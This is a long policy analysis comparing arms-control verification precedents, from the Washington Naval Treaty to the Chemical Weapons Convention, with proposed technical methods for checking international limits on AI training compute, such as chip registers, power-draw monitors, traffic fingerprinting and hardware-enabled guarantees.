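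A counterexample would have to be an agreement that binds major powers, limits development as well as deployment, covers a weapon of real military value for which its owners have no substitute, and includes a way to check compliance. The distinction between development and deployment matters because development is harder to monitor and to undo. If a rival deploys a forbidden weapon, a state that has already developed its own can respond faster than one that must start research from nothing.

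Few agreements could meet all these conditions, so the lack of an exact match is weaker evidence than it may seem. The closest cases are more informative because they show what leading states let others see and what they insisted on hiding.

### Limits that spies and satellites could check

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. It capped each country's total tonnage, and limited each new battleship to 35,000 tons and its guns to 16 inches. It provided for no inspectors, and Coe and Vaynman explain that governments saw no need for them. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and Britain's Admiralty expected to hear about any new one before long. Spies could not tell if a ship was slightly too heavy, but they would have noticed a large excess.

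The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces and agreed on none. Factories that made airliners could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. Inspectors could have watched for both, as Allied officials did in Germany after the First World War. Britain and France both thought those inspections had worked, although Germany trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union, where the officials could not go.

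Britain refused permanent inspection of its forces because it had weaknesses to hide. Its stocks of war material had run so low that France, on finding out, might have stopped relying on Britain's promise to defend it. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". The United States feared that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines. A leading AI state might likewise refuse inspectors to hide that its data centres are less capable than its rivals believe.

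In a footnote, Coe and Vaynman mention that a ban on making motor vehicles, civilian or military, might have needed no inspectors. Spies could have checked compliance, but every country would have had to give up cars and lorries. Simple caps on AI hardware would involve a milder version of this tradeoff, reducing the need for inspectors but also limiting civilian uses.

Italy and Japan built some cruisers heavier than the naval treaties allowed, and Japan left the treaty system at the end of 1936. It then built the battleship *Yamato* behind screens, and American intelligence badly underestimated the ship's size and guns. The *Yamato* broke no treaty, but its construction evidently showed that a determined builder could hide a good deal even in a shipyard.

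The naval treaties are probably the closest thing to a counterexample from before nuclear weapons. Battleships were the main measure of sea power, and the treaties restricted the design of new ones by capping their tonnage and guns. The claim still holds because the treaties had no agreed verification, and because navies could spend on submarines and aircraft instead.

Satellites replaced spies as the means of monitoring missiles. American and Soviet talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964. Coe and Vaynman attribute the success of the similar SALT I talks in 1972 to better satellites, which could reliably monitor missiles in fixed silos. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of the same year, which limited missile defences, barred each side from deliberately hiding things from the other's satellites. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest similar wording to keep large data centres visible.

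The Soviet Union broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by building a radar station at Krasnoyarsk, which was too big to hide. Detection did not bring quick compliance. Egel and Vaynman (2021) note in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that the United States and the Soviet Union resolved the violations only in 1989. The two governments had negotiated a major new treaty in the meantime, so known cheating did not rule out further agreements.

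Emery-Xu and colleagues discount the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as a precedent because the missile defences of 1972 would not have changed the strategic balance. The United States withdrew in 2002, once better defences began to look feasible. Emery-Xu and colleagues make a similar point about the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which banned nuclear weapons in orbit after the superpowers had largely given up on putting weapons there. Light monitoring was enough in both cases, partly because a state would have gained little by cheating.

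### Three inspections or seven

Between 1958 and 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over a ban on all nuclear tests, which would have directly restricted weapons development. Inspections were a constant obstacle. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors.

In 1960 the United States suggested 20 inspections a year under a test ban and the Soviet Union offered three, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in November 1961, saying the West only wanted to send "NATO spies". According to the Arms Control Association, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev again accepted the idea of inspections in a letter of December 19, 1962. By February 1963 the United States had come down to seven inspections, but the Soviet Union would consider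 only two or three.

Khrushchev often argued that more than three inspections amounted to spying. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, officials in Washington also disagreed about how many they needed. Daley points out that each side's number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could tolerate, not a figure derived from seismology.

Suppose, for illustration, that 50 tremors a year were ambiguous and one of them was a secret test. Inspectors who chose sites at random would reach the right one with a probability of

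3 / 50 = 6%

with three visits, and 14% with seven. Neither figure is reassuring. Under either proposal, the inspectors would have depended on other intelligence to send them to the right place.

On July 15, 1963, Khrushchev told the American and British envoys that he would permit no inspections, according to the State Department's *338. Editorial Note*. The three governments then banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where outsiders could detect them without entering the country. Underground tests became routine, and the National Security Archive notes that this helped both superpowers keep developing nuclear arms. The governments had dropped the part of the ban that needed inspectors, which would also have done the most to slow development. This is strong evidence for the claim by Emery-Xu and colleagues.

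In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. American officials long suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the cap, partly because their analysts overestimated the size of Soviet explosions. Seismic waves weaken less under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan than under Nevada, so an explosion of the same size produced a stronger signal there. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site, and a 1990 protocol made such measurements part of the treaty.

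The Threshold Test Ban Treaty was a verified limit on developing a powerful weapon, and Emery-Xu and colleagues omit it from their list of treaties. The treaty does not refute their argument, because both sides could still design and test a wide range of smaller warheads. It may be the best Cold War parallel to a FLOP threshold. The dispute over seismic estimates of test yields also suggests that monitors who calibrate their estimates on their own chips could misjudge a rival's.

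### Inspectors at the factory gate

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The treaty was the first between the superpowers to let each country inspect sites on the other's territory, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Teams Ready to Monitor Soviet INF Compliance* reported. Satellites alone could not verify compliance because the missiles travelled on mobile launchers that could move at night.

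The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". According to Coe and Vaynman, American officials then concluded that they could not accept their own proposal because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. The CIA recommended doing without inspections. The final treaty allowed short-notice visits to listed missile sites and permanent monitoring of one plant in each country. Up to 30 inspectors kept watch around the clock at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah until May 31, 2001, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

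The Votkinsk plant had made the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed, so inspectors had to tell the two apart. A history published by the Federation of American Scientists describes how they did this. Soviet officials declared which railcars carried missiles above a certain length, and American inspectors confirmed the declarations. An X-ray system called CargoScan then measured the length and diameter of the missile's second stage. Inspectors could tell from those two measurements whether the missile was an SS-20 without learning the rest of an SS-25's design.

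Soviet officials nevertheless raised concerns about CargoScan before it went into service. The two sides agreed on changes to the equipment and procedures, and FAS reports that the system could still do what the treaty required. By the end of March 1990 inspectors were using it on railcars leaving the plant. The dispute concerned a single machine at one gate, more than two years after both leaders had signed the treaty. An AI agreement that depended on new monitoring equipment would probably need to allow time for similar disputes.

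The inspectors are not known to have caught a banned missile leaving either plant. The United States knew the Soviet Union could hide some violations elsewhere but judged that risk acceptable. In 2014 the US government publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, a serious violation it had discovered through its own intelligence. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. Resident inspectors at Votkinsk might have missed that missile even if they had stayed, because they were watching one factory for one type of weapon.

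The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties (START) extended inspection to the long-range arsenals that each superpower valued most. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes routine and short-notice inspections under START I, signed in 1991, as well as a permanent foreign presence at certain facilities. New START, signed in 2010, dropped the permanent presence but kept periodic inspections and data exchanges. The appendix by Emery-Xu and colleagues mistakenly lists both treaties as relying only on national technical means.

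Under New START, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors could choose a missile and count the warheads on it. The hosts covered the warheads first, so that inspectors could count them without seeing what they looked like. If the hosts said that a covered object was not nuclear, inspectors could check it with a radiation detector.

The United States and Russia settled disputes under START I in a joint commission. New START's inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia formally halted them in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would keep to the treaty's numerical limits, but Wasil and colleagues note that compliance had become harder to confirm. The treaty ended in February 2026, and VCDNP's *Negotiating Nuclear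 Verification* (2026) observes that nothing has replaced it.

START shows that a leading state may admit inspectors to some of its most sensitive military sites. The treaty limited how many weapons each side deployed but left both free to develop new ones, so it does not overturn the claim by Emery-Xu and colleagues. Its end also shows how an unrelated dispute can stop inspections that had been working.

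### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 comes nearer to a ban on development. It forbids members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, and all the major powers have joined it. It has no inspectors, but members can consult one another about suspected violations and share information voluntarily.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think governments accepted this because violations did not seem critical to their security. A biological weapon could harm the side that used it, and nuclear weapons were a better deterrent. British analysts thought germ weapons would have a "negligible additional deterrent effect" alongside the megaton bomb. A ban also suited the nuclear powers because it denied poorer states a cheaper route to weapons of mass destruction.

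The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected a leak, but Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and the convention gave nobody the right to inspect the site. The outside world learned the scale of the programme only from defectors, beginning in 1989.

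Soviet, American and British teams visited some of one another's sites in 1991, and the three governments agreed on further visits in 1992. The arrangement collapsed within a few years. Russia would not open its military laboratories, and American drug companies objected after Russian teams toured Pfizer sites. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention then spent years negotiating a verification protocol, which the United States rejected in 2001. Wasil and colleagues attribute the rejection to worries about proprietary information. Daley also cites disputes over export controls and biodefence research.

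Frontier AI companies have commercial secrets at least as valuable as those of drug companies. Unless an AI agreement protected those secrets, the companies would probably lobby against inspection even if their governments were willing to accept it.

### Managed access and the chemical weapons ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the strongest precedent for inspecting leading states under the same rules as everyone else. It bans chemical weapons for all 193 members, including the United States, Russia and China. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects declared stockpiles, the plants that destroy them, and civilian chemical factories. Under its supervision, Russia finished destroying about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents in 2017, and the United States about 28,000 tonnes in 2023.

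A member that suspects another of cheating can also request a challenge inspection at any site, declared or not. The organisation needs to give only 12 hours' notice, and the accused state has no right of refusal under the convention. To make such a rule tolerable, negotiators included managed access, which lets inspectors into a sensitive site while the host limits what they can learn there. The host may:

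- remove confidential papers, cover equipment and log off computers;
- restrict chemical analysis to whether banned substances are present;
- let inspectors pick a certain number of rooms or buildings at random, instead of seeing all of them;
- admit only individual inspectors to the most sensitive areas.

If the host withholds something relevant, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in another way. The host may also wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country before letting them into the site. This delay is an acceptable risk with chemicals because their residues can be hard to remove, but an operator could stop a forbidden training run and delete its records much faster.

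The two sides applied the same idea to missiles with the covered warheads and the X-rays at Votkinsk. In each case they first agreed on a narrow question, such as how many warheads a missile carried, and then on a measurement that would reveal little else. The method is less useful if inspectors do not know exactly what they are looking for.

The United States accepted these rules and then wrote exceptions into its own law. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. It also forbids anyone to send samples from American sites to laboratories abroad. A president who used the first power to block a challenge inspection would breach the convention. But the option existed from the start, and any other government could cite it to claim the same freedom.

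Nobody knows whether the United States would go that far, because no member has ever requested a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari observe in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that states do not use the procedure against a violator backed by a great power. Syria, which Russia protected, used chemical weapons repeatedly after joining the convention in 2013. OPCW investigators eventually blamed its government for several attacks, and members suspended some of its rights.

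A leading state probably cheated too. In 2018 the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent that had poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility and had never declared such an agent. Months earlier, inspectors had accurately certified the destruction of Russia's entire declared stockpile, but their finding covered only what Russia had told them about.

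Emery-Xu and colleagues list the convention as a precedent for International Verification in a diagram of governance options, although they also state that no clear precedent exists. Their condition about substitutes reconciles the two claims. By the 1990s, chemical weapons added little to the major powers' nuclear and conventional forces, and Congress had already ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985. The convention therefore shows that leading states will accept intrusive verification on equal terms, at least on paper, for a weapon they are ready to give up.

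### Two attempts to compare treaties by number

In 2026 two teams tried to find patterns across many treaties. Both used a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University, and both worked at short research events. Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, scored the verification provisions of 31 agreements from 0 to 100 during a two-day sprint in April. Their score combines six variables:

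| Variable | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism count | How many ways the agreement provides to check compliance | 2.0 |
| Access depth | How much inspectors may see | 2.0 |
| Trigger automaticity | Whether inspections happen automatically or a state can delay or refuse them | 1.5 |
| Phase coverage | How many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover | 1.5 |
| Inspector independence | Whether a third party inspects or the members inspect each other | Lower |
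| National technical means | Whether the agreement provides for monitoring by satellites and similar tools | Lower |

START I scored highest, at 58.69, followed by New START (56.84), the INF Treaty (53.74) and the 2015 Iran deal (48.82). The Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than the others, with many exceptions. Wan and colleagues explain the highest scores by "political symmetry", meaning that Washington and Moscow had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks from each other.

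That explanation is plausible, but the scores are a rough guide. The weights are a matter of judgement, and an online tool lets users adjust them and see how the rankings change. The Antarctic Treaty lets observers from its leading members enter any station at any time, yet it scored 17.35, slightly less than the Biological Weapons Convention. New START has the second-highest score, although nobody carried out an inspection in its last five years. The scores are based on what a treaty provides for and cannot show whether members complied.

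The other team took part in a hackathon run by Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, where teams had 48 hours to produce a report of four to eight pages, according to *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon*. The team coded 128 agreements for access (the authority to inspect), burden (the work of reporting and complying) and recourse (the right to contest a finding). Access and burden tended to rise together, while recourse lagged behind. Agreements between two states concentrated inspection powers and heavy obligations, while those with many members offered more consultation but weaker inspection.

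The NPT looks fairly mild when its provisions are counted, because the count does not record which states must accept inspection, a limitation the team itself acknowledged. An AI agreement modelled on NPT+ could look equally mild.

A simpler count is more reliable. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues found in *Who Watches?*, another project from the April sprint, that the parties themselves do the checking in 58 of 61 verification mechanisms in two-state treaties. Institutions carry out nine of the 13 challenge procedures in the whole dataset. Precedent suggests that the United States and China would inspect each other under a two-state pact, and that a wider treaty would be more likely to have its own inspectors.

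### Which conditions AI meets

The cases differ in whether the leading states were roughly equal, whether monitors could count what the agreement limited, and whether the states had something else to rely on.

| Agreement | Were leaders equal? | Could monitors count the objects? | What could leaders use instead? | Access they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties | Britain and the United States were; Japan had a lower limit | Yes | Submarines and aircraft | None |
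| Full test ban (failed) | No, the United States was ahead | Not reliably | Nothing that could fully replace tests | None |
| INF Treaty | Equal limits, unequal cuts | Yes, with inspectors | Longer-range, air-launched and sea-launched missiles | Resident inspectors and short-notice visits |
| START treaties | Yes | Yes | Thousands of remaining warheads | Regular inspections |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Not at issue | No | Nuclear weapons | None |
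| Chemical Weapons Convention | Both superpowers had large stocks | Stocks, yes; secret production, no | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Routine inspections, and challenge inspections in law |

Leading states seem to accept a limit mainly when they have another way to defend themselves. Every agreement that succeeded left them one, so the claim by Emery-Xu and colleagues holds up, although it depends heavily on that condition. The kind of verification these states accept depends more on whether there are objects to count. States had a substitute for biological weapons, but no simple measurement could distinguish a weapons laboratory from a vaccine plant.

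Parity is less clearly necessary. Egel and Vaynman challenge the common view that states must be roughly equal before they will want arms control, and the Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States under the INF Treaty. Both sides probably needed to believe that racing would not bring a lasting advantage. Daley thinks the same belief would make the United States and China more willing to warn each other of large training runs. A state that expected a small lead to become permanent would have little reason to do so.

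AI only partly meets these conditions. The United States has far more compute than China, although their best models may be only months apart. Neither government can rule out its rival turning a short lead into a decisive one. That uncertainty could favour an agreement or persuade each side to keep racing.

Chips and large clusters can be counted, which makes AI easier to inspect than biology in this respect. Inspectors would also need a measurable feature that distinguishes a forbidden training run from a permitted one without revealing much else, as the second stage did for missiles at Votkinsk. Training compute is the obvious candidate, but better algorithms make it a less stable marker than the diameter of a missile. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that inspection rules for AI would need continuous revision because capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

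Having a substitute is the hardest condition to meet, because no other technology could obviously replace advanced AI in both the economy and the armed forces. A cap might still leave each side with existing models good enough for most purposes, much as START left each side with enough warheads to deter an attack. That would work only if both governments believed the next generation would not be decisive. Past agreements therefore offer more support for advance notice of training runs, or for a high cap, than for a complete halt.

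An essay from the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) urges states to agree on limits for military AI before their armed forces become too dependent on it to accept any. The history of inspection suggests that agreeing this early would be difficult. The superpowers admitted each other's inspectors only after four decades of building nuclear weapons, when they had a good idea of how much difference one more missile would make. Leading AI states would have to decide on limits while they still disagree about what the next model could do.

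## Technical studies of what can be checked with and without access

Inspectors at Votkinsk could measure missile stages, but inspectors at a data centre would have no equivalent object to measure. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), they would find no physical trace that distinguishes permitted from prohibited computation. They would have to monitor the chips during use or check the operator's records afterwards.

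Wasil and colleagues sort the possible verification methods into three classes: those a state can use alone, those that need the other state to grant access, and those that depend on rules about hardware. They can be compared under a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, about ten times what the strongest systems of 2024 used.

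### What a rival can establish from outside

Of the methods a state can use alone, energy monitoring comes closest to measuring computation. For a large site it might go like this:

1. Analysts find the building in satellite images and estimate its power use from cooling equipment or from grid data that spies obtain.
2. They divide by the power each chip needs. If the site uses 140 megawatts and each chip accounts for 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, it holds about 100,000 chips.
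3. They multiply by the speed of the chips. At 10¹⁵ operations a second and 40% efficiency, the site performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.
4. They divide the limit by that speed:

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 29 days.

The method reveals little that a state could otherwise have kept secret. However, it shows only that the chips could have exceeded the limit in a month, not that they did. The estimate is also sensitive to chip efficiency, since chips that did twice as much work per watt would need only 14 days.

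Light monitoring of computing capacity can still clear the states least able to build a dangerous system, but not the two leaders, the United States and China. A country with 1,000 H100-equivalents would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so a rival that trusted that count would not need to inspect its facilities. If all their chips worked together, China, with roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents, could in principle reach that total in 41 hours, and the United States, with roughly 12.3 million, in under six hours.

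Espionage could fill some of the gap. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), agree that cyberattacks and intelligence work can reveal important information, but doubt that they would give reliable, continuing access to the details of every computation in a rival's data centres.

A complete shutdown is the one rule that outsiders could check fairly well, because a large data centre running in violation would give off heat. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, reaches a similar view in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*. Because the tools for checking workloads are not ready, a treaty to pause training today would probably mean closing data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen. Light monitoring therefore works best for the harshest rule,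 which would also cut off everyone who uses the AI systems running at those sites.

Nuclear safeguards offer some other tools that need little access. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI counterparts to 24 tools the IAEA uses to evaluate states, and asked how hard each would be technically, institutionally and politically, and how soon it could start. Krawec discusses three in detail:

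- **A database of public sources** rates high. The IAEA's version collects news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check the entries. Independent researchers could build one for AI without anyone's permission.
- **Voluntary reporting** rates medium. AI developers already publish documents on the abilities and risks of new models, but they choose what to include.
- **Itemised hardware inventories** rate low, because they would need a central body with the power to demand them.

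Ranking the evidence by its value would almost reverse this order. A database could help analysts find a data centre, but an inventory would give inspectors something to count. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that reports by developers do not replace external oversight.

### What inspectors add once they are inside

A government that lacks good monitoring technology can often make up for it with more access. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) bases much of its optimism on this substitution. It assumes that both governments badly want an agreement and that either might use the full resources of a state to cheat. Inspectors could locate existing chips now, much as they do nuclear material, without waiting for future chips that might prove their location remotely. The state would declare its chips, and inspectors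 would count them and install cameras to record whether any left. Monitors would also follow new chips from the factory to keep the list complete.

Inspectors would discover missing or undeclared chips. The host would have to reveal how many chips it has, their type, and something about the building's layout and security, but not its code, data or models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as currently deployable, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

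Counting chips still does not show what they did. For that, Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which an operator keeps a register of its chips' work, verifiers check the register, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. At the speed assumed above, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours.

The table gives the largest share of chip-hours that could go unexplained over 90 days without being enough for such a run. It assumes the worst case, in which a cheater can combine spare time on chips in different places.

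| What the register covers | Chip-hours in 90 days | Largest share that can go unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| One site with 100,000 chips | 216 million | 32% |
| China, about 1.7 million chips | 3.7 billion | 1.9% |
| United States, about 12.3 million chips | 26.6 billion | 0.26% |

The more compute a state has, the larger the share of that compute it must account for. Verifiers could leave almost a third of one site's work unexplained, but the United States would have to explain more than 99.7% of its chips' work. At a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, every share in the last column would fall to a tenth of its listed value.

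Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a related system for AI companies that would log each workload's chip-hours and purpose. They consider the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, but argue that extra measures could keep the error to about 6% even against companies under strong pressure to cheat. If that means 6% of chip-hours, the system would be more than precise enough for the single site above, but across the whole United States it would leave room for about 23 forbidden runs. This error would matter much less under the kind of rule they have in mind. In their example, a company cuts the share of its compute used for improving AI from 66% to 20%, a change large enough to be obvious despite a 6% error.

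A chip register does not help with unregistered chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a developer can evade almost any limit on AI research by using compute that nobody effectively monitors. In the running example, about 8,000 hidden chips, or half a percent of China's total, could finish a forbidden run in a year. A facility of that size would be slightly too small for outside monitors to find, according to the only available estimate.

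Verifiers have several ways to check the hours on the register. For example, they could rerun parts of randomly chosen declared jobs to see whether the results match. This would expose code and data to whoever ran the check, so it would have to be done in a data centre that both governments trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

They find a cruder method more promising. Inspectors could divide a cluster into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between them. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange updates. For a model with 100 billion parameters, a full set of updates at two bytes each would be 200 gigabytes. A word or part of a word sent to a customer takes only a couple of hundred bytes, even with the extra data needed to send it. The slow connections would therefore let the chips serve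 customers but make a large training run very inefficient. One group working alone would need about 62 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

Inspectors would have to check the wiring and make sure nobody changed it, but they would never need to see any code. The limit would become less effective if researchers found ways to train with much less communication. It also targets only the main phase of training, and Scher and Thiergart think future agreements may need to cover later refinement and the use of finished models.

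### Reading a chip's power supply

Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that power use would probably be a poor guide to what chips were doing if a state was trying to hide it. Two prototypes from autumn 2026 suggest that power use may be a good guide, at least for individual chips.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip with a probe on its supply. The 930 five-second recordings covered 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Training was easy to recognise by the moment at which the software adjusts the model's parameters. The researchers then tried four ways of disguising training as inference (the use of a finished model), and tested their detector on each disguise without having shown it that one before. The detector caught at least 99% of the training under three of the four disguises.

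Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, built a monitor that needs no examples of forbidden work. It first learns the pattern of current when a chip is idle or doing inference, and then raises an alarm at anything else. Kimpson tested it on 23.4 hours of recordings, with training disguised in five ways:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Short windows of forbidden training | At least 99.9% flagged |
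| Episodes of training hidden among declared inference | All 188 detected |
| Typical delay before detection | 3.0 seconds |
| False alarms | One in 8.8 hours of permitted work |

If each of 100,000 chips had its own monitor that raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, since a run of 10²⁶ FLOP within a year would occupy about 8,000 chips at a time. Whether that would work depends on how often false alarms happen on many chips at once, which testing chips individually cannot measure.

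The monitor also needs to learn from a sample that accurately represents permitted work. If the sample is incomplete, inspectors will notice because the alarm will go off almost constantly. But if the operator ran training while the monitor was learning, the monitor may later miss hidden training without any sign of a problem. Someone therefore has to confirm what the chip was doing while the sample was collected, perhaps by briefly inspecting the code.

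Both papers emphasise that outsiders can take these measurements without relying on the operator's own readings, which the operator could fake. The outsiders would still need access to the power supply inside the data centre, which makes this a fairly mild form of intrusive verification. A rival would learn when each chip was working and on what kind of job, but would not see the model or its data.

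### Fingerprinting what enters and leaves

Power readings can show that a chip is doing inference, but not whether it is running the model that the operator declared. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way to check this without showing the other side any of the data. Their design uses hashes, short strings computed from data. Changing the data changes the hash, but nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the data. The system would work as follows:

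1. All traffic between the data centre and the outside world goes through a gateway.
2. The gateway evens out the timing of messages and replaces the parts of their headers that could hide information. The random numbers for this come from a procedure in which both sides take part, so neither can choose them.
3. The gateway computes a hash of the content and sends only the hash to the verifier.
4. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the operator can confirm that no secrets are leaving.
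5. The operator stores the original data.
6. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random. The operator sends the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and reports whether the declared model produced that output.

The last step can be cheap because the number of checks does not depend on the amount of traffic. If an operator misreports a fraction p of its records, k random checks find at least one false record with probability

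1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With 3,200 checks, a verifier has a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreports one record in a thousand. If the operator misreported one in ten thousand, the verifier would need about ten times as many checks for the same chance.

The design is meant to stop a state from getting the results of secret work out of the data centre. It does not directly prevent the work itself, so a state could perhaps still use a forbidden model if it only wanted to do so inside the data centre. The design assumes that inspectors have found every cable, that no one can carry data out by another route, and that the secure facility can repeat AI computations closely enough to tell an unintentional discrepancy from a falsified record. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built a demonstration device, but they expect that a few engineers could do so in a few months.

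*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a similar but broader system. This system also separates collecting evidence from analysing it, and the analysis runs on computers with no outside connection. Mathematical proofs of what a computer did could replace that analysis if they become efficient enough.

Such proofs are improving quickly. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described the best available ones as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a company commit to a model and later prove that the model produced a given response. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts FlashProve's overhead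 at 70 to 95 times ordinary inference. Anthropic sees verifying limits on the pace of AI as one possible use.

With that much overhead, proving every response would be impractical, but proving a random one in a thousand would add only 7% to 9.5%. The proof would show that the declared model produced the response, but not whether other chips were being used for training, so verifiers would still have to account for the rest of the hardware.

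Much of this work concerns inference because it is easier to check a simple rule that monitored chips may only run approved models. Plan A's verification supplement recommends starting with inference-only verification and adding verified training later. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into that approach. Checking that training stays below a limit is arguably harder, but a limit would allow some training to continue. Verifying a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP requires this harder check unless the two governments are willing to ban all training at the monitored sites.

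### Putting the monitor in the chip

The third class in Wasil and colleagues' scheme includes chips that would report unauthorised use automatically. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a secure processor that works alongside the AI chip:

1. The processor records which data the chip handled and how, in a digital receipt.
2. It combines receipts from many chips into a description of how the operator produced a result, such as a trained model.
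3. The operator passes on a summary with only the facts the agreement requires, for instance that training stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP.
4. If doubts remain, a representative of the verifier examines the underlying data in a controlled room and takes away only what they can remember.

This could in principle give the most precise answer while disclosing the least information. An AI system might eventually replace the person in the last step, since both sides could erase its memory afterwards.

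Harack and colleagues note that nobody can check the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so a government could not rule out that a monitoring feature in the chip was also spying on it or concealing a loophole. New chips with such a feature would also take several years to make up a meaningful part of the world's compute. Devices attached outside the chip can use older, simpler components that both sides can inspect or manufacture together, and Harack and colleagues think engineers might build and install these devices within months.

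### The Oxford estimate of five years

Harack and colleagues, many of them at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, deliberately made the problem hard. They assume that:

- developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency;
- better algorithms rapidly increase what a given amount of compute can do;
- armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work;
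- treaties may need to regulate even that secret work in detail.

The first assumption is the one behind the table of chip-hours above, and it means that monitors can't ignore small sites. Under these conditions, Harack and colleagues judge whether states could verify several kinds of agreement today, and whether they could after five years of serious effort:

| Agreement | Today | After five years |
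|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge or chips | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

States could thus already verify some cooperative parts of a non-proliferation-style regime, such as sharing chips as compensation, but not yet detailed limits on what the leading states compute.

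The proposed solution would place single-purpose devices in each data centre's network to issue commitments, which work like the hashes in Cankaya and colleagues' design. The two governments would also build a neutral data centre together and inspect all its hardware. For each check, the operator would send the real data to the neutral data centre, which would confirm that the data matched the commitments, test it against the rules and release only the result. The verifier could also keep its tests secret so that the other side could not prepare for them. Another version would use security features that some AI chips already have.

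Either version would allow good monitoring without giving inspectors unrestricted views of the data, which would relieve much of the conflict between transparency and security. But both versions concentrate the risk in one building. If either side broke into the neutral data centre, it might obtain the rival's most valuable models and secret military work. The centre's location also matters, because the host country could seize it if the agreement collapsed.

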